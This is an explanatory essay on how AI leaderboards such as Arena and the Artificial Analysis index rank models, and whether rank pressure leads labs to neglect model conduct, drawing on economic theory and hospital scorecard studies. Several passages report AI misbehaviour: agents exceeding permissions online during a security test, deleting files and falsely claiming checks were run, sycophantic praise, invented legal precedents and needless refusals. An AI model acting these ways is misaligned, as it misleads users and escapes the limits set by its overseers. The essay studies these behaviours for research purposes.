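# Do capability leaderboards push AI labs to release badly behaved models?

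## AI leaderboards, model conduct and the question asked

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks artificial intelligence models. Most leaderboards cover large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most rank them by capability, meaning how well they do tasks or how often people prefer their answers. The companies that train and release these models, known as labs, watch the leaderboards closely and quote them in public. A common worry is that competing for high rankings leads labs to release models before testing them properly, or to neglect how the models behave. Judging that worry requires knowing what the leaderboards measure.

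### Ranking by votes

Arena, the best-known ranking by votes, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the university research group LMSYS, and later moved to its own site as LMArena, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) recounts. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

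Simply counting wins would give an unfair ranking, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would win often. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use instead a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model $m$ one number, its strength $\xi_m$, and makes the probability that a voter prefers $m$ to a rival $m'$ depend only on the difference between their strengths:

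$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

If two models are equally strong, each has a one-half chance of winning. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Some pairs come up more often than others, so Arena also weights each vote to offset how likely its pair was to appear.

For display, Arena moves the strengths onto the scale of the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, give the recipe as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, and call the change cosmetic. The recipe yields true Elo points if the strengths are in powers of ten; from strengths in the form above, the multiplier is 400/ln 10, or about 174. With ratings $R$ on the Elo scale the formula becomes:

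$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{m'} - R_m)/400}}$$

If one model is rated 1500 and another 1400, the 100-point lead gives odds of $10^{100/400} = 10^{0.25} \approx 1.78$ to 1, and $1.78/2.78 \approx 0.64$. Voters should therefore prefer the higher-rated model in about 64% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. A third model rated 1300 would trail the leader by 200 points and should still win about 24% of the time against it, a prediction the formula gives even if voters have never compared the two directly.

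The gaps at the top are much smaller than that. Arena has listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, and a one-point lead corresponds to winning 50.1% of comparisons. Since November 2025, Arena has published both a raw rank for each model, which no two models share, and a rank spread, which is the range of places that the margins of error allow. Two models whose spreads overlap are statistically tied. But Arena sorts the table by raw rank, so one of them still appears above the other, and a lab can advertise that place.

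The ratings need some correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for May 2026 describes two biases in a new stream of votes. Voters favoured the model shown on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had produced the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the formula to correct for both. Researchers have also compared rating systems by ranking models on part of the vote data and checking the ranks against win rates in the rest (University of Michigan, 2025). Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results.

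Arena now also ranks agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It ranks them by what happens in real working sessions, such as whether the user approves the result or complains about it. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 107 points above the next model on 22 November. That gap doesn't translate into a 64% win rate, because it isn't based on paired votes.

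### Ranking by test batteries

The other main kind of leaderboard gives every model the same set of tests and averages the scores. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists a minor revision, 5.0.1, which also has nine tests.

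| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business tasks that end in spreadsheets, presentations or memos | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across simulated office applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers that rest on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% |
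| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex technical work at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows that scientists wrote | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Recall of facts | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Avoiding invented answers | 5% |
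| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Most of the tests yield a percentage directly. AA-Briefcase yields an Elo rating, because graders compare the models' work in pairs, and Artificial Analysis has to convert it. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, gives the conversion as (Elo − 500)/2000, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off. A rating of 1500 thus becomes 0.5 and contributes 7.5 points out of a possible 15. Raschka's figures for one model, Mistral Large 4, show the final averaging: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions come to about 26, which is also its official total. (The two can differ slightly, partly because Artificial Analysis freezes the Briefcase rating in the official score.)

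The battery of tests changes fast. In June 2026 the test with the most weight, at 20%, was GDPval-AA v2, which uses tasks from real occupations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September Artificial Analysis had halved its weight, and version 5.0 of the battery leaves it out. VentureBeat reported that an earlier overhaul was made because the leading models had become so good at the older tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. A model can therefore move up or down the table because the tests changed, and Raschka warns against reading scores from different versions as if they were on one scale.

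### Capability and conduct

Conduct is how a model behaves while doing a task: whether it is honest, refuses harmful requests, avoids flattery and stays within its permissions.

Suppose a user asks a model for its opinion of a business plan that counts the same revenue twice, and the model praises the plan's ambition without mentioning the error. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the model should correct them or express doubt. Or suppose a lawyer asks for a precedent and the model supplies a case name, a court and a year for a judgment that doesn't exist. The model couldn't answer correctly because it lacked the knowledge, but whether it admits that or makes something up is a matter of conduct.

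Agents can also exceed their permissions. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, set agents a cybersecurity challenge, some of them took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while trying to complete it. Most of these actions came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple came from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Arena found more everyday lapses in the 90,000 working sessions it examined, where agents deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they never ran.

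Capable models can fail in these ways too. The flattering model may have noticed the double counting, and an agent needs considerable skill to get anywhere it shouldn't be. Capability is what a model can do, and a test of conduct has to examine what it does under pressure to behave badly. Petrova and Burden (2026) built such a test in *Pressure Reveals Character*, using 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and conversations that escalate over several turns. Their categories are honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and oversight) and scheming. Refusals are harder to judge, because a model can also fail its user by refusing too much, for example by not explaining the dosage on a packet of painkillers.

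Capability indices measure conduct to a small extent. Artificial Analysis scores a model's accuracy separately from how often it invents answers, so two equally accurate models can get different scores. But the hallucination component has a weight of only 5% in its index. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 60% to 20%, a very large improvement for anyone relying on its answers, would gain two points. It could gain the same two points by raising its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 20 percentage points. AutomationBench-AA, which makes up another 5%, gives no credit for a task in which the model violates a guardrail (a limit on what it may do). The rest of the index measures whether the model gets tasks right.

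### How a model reaches release

Labs differ in their procedures and keep much of them private, but the usual order is roughly this:

1. The lab trains a base model on a very large body of text and other data.
2. It trains that model further on example answers, on people's or other models' ratings of answers, and on tasks with checkable results. This stage shapes much of the model's conduct and often produces several candidate versions.
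3. Staff run capability tests on the candidates and compare them with rival models.
4. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, look for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. The lab retrains the model or adds safeguards where they find problems.
5. The lab may try out candidates on real users, including anonymously on Arena.
6. Managers choose a version and a date, weighing the test results against cost and what competitors are doing.
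7. The lab releases the model, usually with a table of scores and a report on safety tests, and the leaderboards add it.

Pressure from rankings could affect what a lab trains the model to do, which candidate it picks, and how long it runs safety tests. Arena's anonymous trials are the clearest example of a leaderboard being involved before release. Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), let a lab enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, unless the lab withdraws it first, and reports the results privately. After the public launch, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

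One of these rules lets a lab list a model on the public table before general release if the lab publicly commits to making the model available within two weeks of the score's publication and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical. If the lab misses the deadline or changes the model, Arena takes the entry down until it can evaluate the model again. The rule is clearly meant to stop labs from advertising scores for models that nobody can use. But a lab that finds a conduct problem in those two weeks and stops to fix it also loses its place for a while. The penalty is mild, and labs can avoid it by not asking for an early listing.

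### The claim in four links

The worry about leaderboards can be restated as a chain of four claims:

1. A higher rank brings a lab users or money.
2. Labs therefore aim at ranks when they train models and choose which versions to release.
3. Good conduct earns nothing in the ranks, or costs places.
4. As a result, models behave worse, or labs cut their testing short.

To find out whether ranks bring users or money, researchers can follow sales, traffic or investment after a rank changes. The best cases are those in which the rank changed for a reason other than quality, such as a change in an index's weights, which reorders the table while the models stay the same. Hospitals, universities and schools have been publicly ranked for much longer than AI labs, and records of where patients and students went offer a comparison. The rest of the chain, though, requires only that labs believe ranks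 bring users or money, whether or not they do.

The leaderboards' own records, and documents and testimony from inside the labs, can help show whether labs aim for high ranks. A high score is weak evidence, because a better model will also rise. Stronger evidence is work that makes sense only as an attempt to improve a model's rank. For example, in 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena that Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field knows much better how to raise scores than how to decide which scores are worth raising. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company sells evaluations to customers that include labs. This shows a demand for users' verdicts, but a lab might want them to improve its product as much as its rank.

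Leaderboards could harm model conduct in two ways. If good conduct simply doesn't improve a model's rank, it suffers only to the extent that a lab diverts money, staff and time from it to pursue rank, and a lab with plenty of all three could do both. Much economic theory applies to this case. If voters actually prefer flattery to correction, training a model to win votes would make it more sycophantic however large the lab's budget was. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to compare votes and test scores with separate measurements of conduct. The answer may also depend on the leaderboard. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains how to switch on a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account, while the default ranking leaves voters to judge accuracy.

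The last claim, that conduct or testing suffers, is the hardest to establish. The direct evidence would be accounts of particular release decisions, such as a shortened test, a launch brought forward or a warning that managers overrode. Controlled experiments can show whether people or AI systems grow careless when they compete. But labs would compete for customers, staff and investors even without public rankings, so a launch rushed out to beat a rival may have nothing to do with Arena. Blaming the leaderboard itself requires cases where a public ranking appeared or changed while competition stayed much the same, which is one reason the older rankings of hospitals and schools are useful. A trend in conduct would not settle the matter either. Arena's study of agent sessions found that alignment, its term for good conduct in agents, was improving from one generation of models to the next.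 Rankings could still be doing harm if conduct would have improved faster without them, but showing that requires an estimate of what labs would otherwise have done.

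## What economic theory predicts when only part of quality is ranked

Predicting what labs would do without rankings requires a theory of how rewarding one task changes effort on another. Holmstrom and Milgrom developed such a theory in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example was a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly. Economists use the term "multitasking problem" for the way rewarding a measured task can draw effort away from unmeasured ones.

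### A lab with two tasks

Suppose a lab chooses how much effort $c$ to put into capability and how much effort $b$ to put into conduct. Each unit of capability effort earns $w$, the reward that a higher rank brings. Each unit of conduct effort earns $v$, which comes from customers who notice good conduct, from the consciences of the lab's staff and from the law. The total cost of the effort is

$$\frac{c^2 + b^2}{2} + kcb$$

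Because of the squared terms, each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The most important number is $k$, which lies between −1 and 1 and determines how work on capability affects the cost of work on conduct. A positive $k$ means that work on capability raises that cost, a negative $k$ means that it lowers it, and if $k$ is zero the two don't affect each other.

The lab adds capability effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, so that $w = c + kb$. It does the same for conduct, so that $v = b + kc$. Solving the two equations together gives

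$$b = \frac{v - kw}{1 - k^2} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{w - kv}{1 - k^2}$$

Now let the reward for rank rise from 0.6 to 0.8 while the reward for conduct stays at 0.4.

| | Conduct effort $b$ | Capability effort $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | falls from 0.13 to 0 | rises from 0.53 to 0.80 |
| $k = 0$ | stays at 0.40 | rises from 0.60 to 0.80 |
| $k = -0.5$ | rises from 0.93 to 1.07 | rises from 1.07 to 1.33 |

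In the first row, the lab stops working on conduct, although its customers and staff care about conduct as much as before. It now does so much capability work that even the first unit of conduct work would cost 0.4, as much as it would earn. Raising $w$ beyond 0.8 does no further damage, because $b$ is already zero. A researcher who studied a lab only in that range would wrongly conclude that rank had no effect on conduct.

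Suppose next that the ranking starts to count conduct, so that a quarter of the 0.8 reward for capability moves to conduct. Both rewards are then 0.6, and with $k = 0.5$, effort on conduct rises from zero to 0.4 while effort on capability halves to 0.4. Including conduct in the score can therefore greatly reduce effort on capability when the two compete for the same resources.

The analysis so far assumes that the ranking ignores conduct. If voters prefer flattery, good conduct also loses votes. Suppose a unit of conduct effort reduces the lab's rank reward by a quarter of what a unit of capability effort adds. The lab's reward per unit of conduct effort is then $v - 0.25w$. Raising $w$ from 0.6 to 0.8 cuts conduct effort from 0.25 to 0.20, even with $k = 0$.

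An employer can deal with the multitasking problem by paying less for the measured task. Suppose a unit of capability is worth 1 to society and a unit of conduct 1.6, while the lab still earns only 0.4 for conduct and $k$ is 0.5. The best reward for capability is its worth minus $k$ times the gap between what conduct is worth and what the lab earns for it, or $1 - 0.5 \times (1.6 - 0.4) = 0.4$. Holmstrom and Milgrom take the idea further with the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can see whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If those are essential, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This only works if the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work without extra pay, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is true of many workers.

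Leaderboards have no such employer, because Arena decides how to count votes but customers and investors decide what first place is worth. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the multitasking model to AI benchmarks. In its version with two competing labs, each lab's effort is proportional to the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. The benchmark's designer can't change that gap, only how much weight each test item gets. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models a contest among many labs in which evaluators also choose the weights.

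How much weight should an item get? In the simplest case that Haupt and colleagues solve, with one lab and one item, the best weight is

$$\text{value to society} \times \frac{x}{x + rs}$$

where $x$ is how easily the lab can improve on the item, $s$ is how noisy the results are and $r$ is how much the lab dislikes risk. If $x$ equals $rs$, the item should get half the weight that its value would suggest. This is awkward for conduct. A test of honesty whose results vary a lot from run to run gives a cautious lab little reason to invest, and the formula marks it down however important honesty is.

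Haupt and colleagues also show that weighting all items equally isn't neutral. For each question in a standard test set, they found the cheapest way to improve a small model's answer. This was training on example answers for about half of the questions, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a third, and more of the initial training on text for only 14%. Equal weights would therefore steer labs towards weaknesses that training on example answers can fix. They valued each question using surveys of what workers want from AI, which, as they acknowledge, omit safety harms to other people. Their results therefore help show which capabilities a benchmark promotes, but offer hardly any guidance on how much weight conduct should have.

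### What would make *k* positive or negative

Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly analyse a worker who divides a single stock of attention among tasks, which is the extreme case of $k = 1$. The formulas above don't work in that case, and the worker puts all their attention into whichever task pays more. A lab's budget is somewhat like this. Computers running safety tests can't be training the next model, and engineers tracing a conduct problem aren't improving the model's coding.

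Spending more money can reduce the tradeoff between capability and good behavior. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, so that no one has to choose between them. A lab does this when it sets up a safety team with its own staff and computers. But both teams share a model and a release date, so two more weeks of testing also delay the capability team by two weeks, however many people the lab hires. Some good behavior also conflicts with capability within the model itself. Training it to refuse dangerous chemistry questions may make it refuse some harmless ones, and a user who wanted an answer will count that as a failure.

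Other conduct work probably has a negative $k$. An agent that deletes files without permission, or reports checks that it never ran, also does its tasks badly. Fixing these faults is likely to improve its task scores, and the tools engineers build to find them will also catch ordinary bugs. Training a model to identify questions it can't answer reliably may help in the same way, since it can then look up the answers.

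So $k$ varies across different aspects of safety. It is likely to be lowest for reliability and highest for slow tests of dangerous abilities, which take calendar time and add nothing to a score. If so, rank pressure (the incentive a public ranking gives a producer to improve what the ranking measures) could make models more dependable in everyday work but shorten the tests for rare and serious harm, and an average over all kinds of conduct would hide the difference.

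A customer who wants a model to be both capable and honest raises $v$, the reward for honesty, but does not change $k$. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the best rewards depend on how the tasks interact in the worker's costs, but not on how they interact in the employer's benefits.

### Races and knowledge of rivals

The two-task lab takes its rewards as given. In a race, what a lab gains from cutting corners also depends on how close its rivals are, and a public table lets every lab see that. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI; a journal published the article in 2016. The race works like this:

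1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. A large $\mu$ means skill matters more than corner-cutting.

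Suppose at first that two teams, with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by half that amount, because capabilities are spread over a range of 2. The cut also makes winning riskier by the full amount, but the team would win only half the time, so its expected loss is also half the amount. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

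If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take larger risks. In the solution, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so a team that draws a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75% risk of disaster if it wins. The stronger team always wins, so a risk that high occurs only when both teams are weak. The overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so that a rival taking no precautions could at most tie. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore runs a 70% risk, and because close races are common, the overall risk is 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information".

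Their formulas don't always put public information last, as a second case with less enmity and a smaller role for skill makes clear:

| What the teams know | Risk with $e = 1$, $\mu = 2$ | Risk with $e = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Labs' ignorance about their own models is safest in both columns, but labs test their models constantly and can hardly go back to not knowing. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two rows, and which of them is safer depends on the column.

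In the race modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes that one assumption by letting luck play a part. The chance of winning follows the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for its ratings, and a parameter called decisiveness sets the curve's steepness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 99% chance when it is 50. As decisiveness approaches infinity, the model becomes the Armstrong race.

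News about a rival has two opposing effects. If two competitors learn that they are far apart, both can relax. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Einstein's remark after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. If competitors learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on how much a small cut in safety improves the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less dangerous than private information except when decisiveness is high, meaning that a very small lead decides the winner. They also find that the danger grows with the loser's influence on safety. This matters for AI because labs that trail the leader also release their models.

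When the top models on Arena are statistically tied, their order is partly luck, which makes the race less decisive in this sense. But if customers and investors reward the top-ranked model and ignore the margins of error, a tiny lead brings a large prize, and a lab has more reason to cut back on testing to gain that lead. We can't tell from the economic models whether customers and investors behave this way.

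The race models also differ from competition between AI labs in other ways. A leaderboard mostly reports on models that are already public, which rivals could test for themselves, so it adds less information than a move from the second row of the table to the third. The second-place lab still earns money, which corresponds to low enmity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of rivalry between states, a laggard facing only moderate hostility holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. These differences make real competition look safer than competition in the models. But in the race models, the winner loses everything in a disaster, and fear of that loss is the main restraint. A lab whose model flatters its users or invents court cases loses far less, so it has less reason to be careful.

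### How the method of aggregation changes incentives

The formula that a leaderboard uses to combine votes or test results also affects what labs want to build. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) compares two formulas. The win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. The weighted win rate, which the paper proposes, multiplies the chance that a user picks the model by the value of its answer. In practice, users might supply that value by rating their chosen answer on a scale of 1 to 10.

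In one example, an existing model gives answers worth 5 points on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has 12 points to divide between them. Users usually pick the better answer, but they make more mistakes when the answers are close in value. If the newcomer puts 6 points into each task, it wins 73% of the time. If it puts all 12 into one task, it almost always wins on that task and almost never on the other, for an average of 50%. A lab that wants a high win rate will therefore spread its effort evenly and produce a model that is much like the existing one but slightly better.

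Users would be better off if the newcomer specialised, because they could then use a different model for each task. Their total value over the two tasks is 10 with the existing model alone, about 11.5 if the newcomer spreads its points and about 17 if it specialises. The newcomer also scores higher on the weighted win rate by specialising, averaging 6 over the two tasks instead of about 4.4.

Win rates don't always make models alike, because a weaker newcomer, with 8 points, gets a higher win rate by specialising. Improvements don't always help users either. If one model's answer is worth 5 and its rival's is worth 1, users get 4.9 on average. If the rival's answer improves to 4, the average falls to 4.7, because users now choose the worse answer 27% of the time instead of about 2%.

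Donahue and Raghavan also tested the idea on scores from MT-Bench-101, a benchmark with 13 tasks, each scored out of 10. They gave a hypothetical new model 120 points to distribute across the tasks, competing against the three weakest models. Spreading the points over all the tasks, with scores between about 6 and 10, maximised its win rate. Scoring 10 on twelve tasks and zero on the thirteenth maximised its weighted win rate. The best allocation for users was the same as this second allocation, except that the model gave no answer on the thirteenth task.

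That exception is the part of the work that bears on conduct. Users occasionally pick a worthless answer by mistake, so the win rate favours giving one over staying silent. The weighted win rate is zero either way. Neither formula rewards a model for declining a question it can't answer well, such as by responding "I don't know" when asked for a legal precedent. Donahue and Raghavan leave this as an open problem. To favour that response, a misleading answer would have to score lower than no answer, for example by having a negative value.

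Specialisation is also a doubtful goal for conduct. Someone who gets poor legal advice from one model can take legal questions to another, but can't get code from one model and honesty from another. If a leaderboard treated honesty as one more task, a weighted win rate could lead some labs to give up on honesty and excel at other tasks. The weighted formula also relies on users' judgement even more than the plain one. If people overrate flattering answers, a flattering model gains both when they choose it and when they rate it.

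*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares ways of combining many tests into a ranking and finds that averaging win rates makes the ranking harder to manipulate, because a lab has to improve on more tests to move up. But models near the top can still gain places by improving on a few well-chosen tests, so labs still have an incentive to chase rank.

### When theory predicts no neglect

In the two-task example, rank pressure, however strong, doesn't reduce conduct effort if the ranking doesn't penalise good conduct and $k$ is zero or negative. This complementarity case is most plausible for the everyday reliability of agents. Even then, conduct can fall short of what society wants, because a lab that earns too little for conduct will put too little effort into it with or without a leaderboard.

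If $k$ is positive, the reward for conduct, $v$, has to rise with the reward for rank, $w$, to keep conduct effort from falling. With $k = 0.5$, an increase of 0.2 in $w$ leaves conduct effort unchanged if $v$ rises by 0.1. Reputation could provide that increase. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that fast-food companies give the managers of their own restaurants little or no performance pay, while franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales. It is safe to reward franchisees this steeply because they also bear the loss if they let the business run down. A lab owns its reputation in the same way, and a lab that expects to be selling models in ten years has reason to protect it.

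Reputation discourages bad conduct only if customers find out about it. They soon notice an agent that deletes their files. Flattery is harder to spot, and customers may never learn that a lab shortened a test for dangerous abilities unless something goes wrong. If customers discover one lapse in four, reputation provides only a quarter of the incentive it would if they discovered every lapse. The person who sets the release date may also care less about the lab's reputation than its owners do, particularly if a successful launch leads to promotion.

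Liability can fill some of these gaps, because it makes a lab pay for harm to people who never chose its product. In the model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), safer strategies spread among competing developers when unsafe development carries a high private cost. A lab may also care about other people's welfare for its own reasons. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that weighs the security of software users against the cost of delay, and the lab's best choice is to give defenders a new model before everyone else.

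The threat of damages changes $v$ only to the extent that the lab expects to pay them. The lab will pay only if courts can trace the harm to the model and the lab has the money. If one large judgment would bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to guard more carefully against a harm ten times that size. Liability is therefore likely to work best for frequent, moderate and traceable harms, such as a false statement that makes a client lose a lawsuit, and worst for the rare catastrophes in the race models.

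## Hospital and nursing home scorecards

Economic theory doesn't settle whether public scores cause neglect, but health care offers a way to check. Around 1990, American governments began publishing quality scores for hospitals, and later for nursing homes. Some states published scores before others, so researchers can compare places with and without them.

### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

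In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary artery bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and that November Pennsylvania began publishing both kinds. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise a hospital that took sicker patients would look worse.

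*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might turn sick patients away despite the adjustment. Doctors can see things about a patient that the state's records miss. A mediocre hospital is harder to tell from a good one if it operates mainly on healthier patients, who do well almost anywhere. And results for very sick patients are less predictable, so a few unlucky deaths can badly damage a surgeon's published record. In one survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients.

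Surveys can't show how many patients went without surgery or what happened to them, so Dranove and colleagues used 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They took the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards appeared and subtracted the change in other states over the same period.

Dranove and colleagues also followed two groups of patients, those having bypass surgery and those having heart attacks. Surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance, so they can choose whom to accept. A heart attack is an emergency, and the patient nearly always stays at the hospital where they arrive, so hospitals have little control over which heart attack patients they treat. The researchers measured how ill patients were beforehand by adding up what hospitals had charged for treating them in the previous year.

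| Change in average hospital spending in the year before admission, 1990 to 1994 | Heart attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All states without these report cards | +9.4% | +0.1% |

By this measure, heart attack patients became sicker at about the same rate everywhere, while bypass patients became noticeably healthier only where there were report cards. After controlling for hospital type and national trends, Dranove and colleagues estimated the drop in bypass patients' prior illness at 3.7% to 5.3%.

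Among heart attack patients, the share who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, on a base of 13.1%. But all the extra operations went to people who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had no more bypass surgery than before, and their rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, on a base of 8.8%. Both groups also waited longer for treatment.

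Healthier patients benefited slightly, with a small fall in readmissions for heart failure. Sicker patients did considerably worse. Relative to the change for healthier patients, their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 percentage points, on a base of 5.5%. Hospital spending on the average patient rose by around 4%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in the other.

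Dranove and colleagues still found harm to sicker patients when they used only the three neighbouring states for comparison, although the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. They also found one clear benefit. Teaching hospitals, which are probably better than average, began to treat a sicker mix of heart attack patients, as one would hope if the report cards helped people with the most at stake find good care.

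### Why other studies found an improvement

Several earlier studies had reached much more favorable conclusions. Hannan and colleagues (1994) examined all 57,187 patients who had bypass surgery alone at New York's 30 bypass hospitals and whose stays ended between 1989 and 1992. The share who died in hospital fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. Adjusted for the patients' recorded condition, the death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

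That comparison includes no other state, and surgery was getting safer in many places. Ghali, Ash and colleagues, in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that adjusted mortality in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting, fell by 35% between 1990 and 1992 and had fallen by 42% by 1994. New York still improved more than the country as a whole. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally.

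All of these figures describe people who had the operation, and such figures can improve while patients as a whole do worse. Suppose a hospital has 100 candidates for surgery. Eighty are at low risk, and 2% of them die after the operation. The other twenty are at high risk, and 10% die if they have surgery and 25% if they don't. If the hospital operates on everyone, it can expect 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it turns away ten of the high-risk patients, it can expect 2.6 deaths among 90 operations, and its published rate falls to 2.9%. But expected deaths among the ten it turned away rise from 1 to 2.5, so the total for all 100 patients rises from 3.6 to 5.1. Risk adjustment corrects for this only if the records include what put those patients at high risk.

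Dranove and colleagues checked whether this could account for the disagreement by applying the earlier method to their own data. One-year mortality among bypass patients alone fell by about one percentage point after the report cards, in line with Peterson and colleagues' work. Across all heart attack patients, including those whom surgeons had turned away, they found no such improvement.

This is the best available explanation, though it doesn't resolve every conflict. Peterson and colleagues found that New York's surgical patients were becoming riskier, and that the share of residents who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Neither result fits well with surgeons widely refusing hard cases. However, their data end in 1992, when published rates for individual surgeons were new and Pennsylvania had barely started publishing scorecards. Dranove and colleagues have the stronger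 design for judging whether patients in general gained, because they include people who never had surgery. But they observed at most the first four years, and hospitals may need longer to improve.

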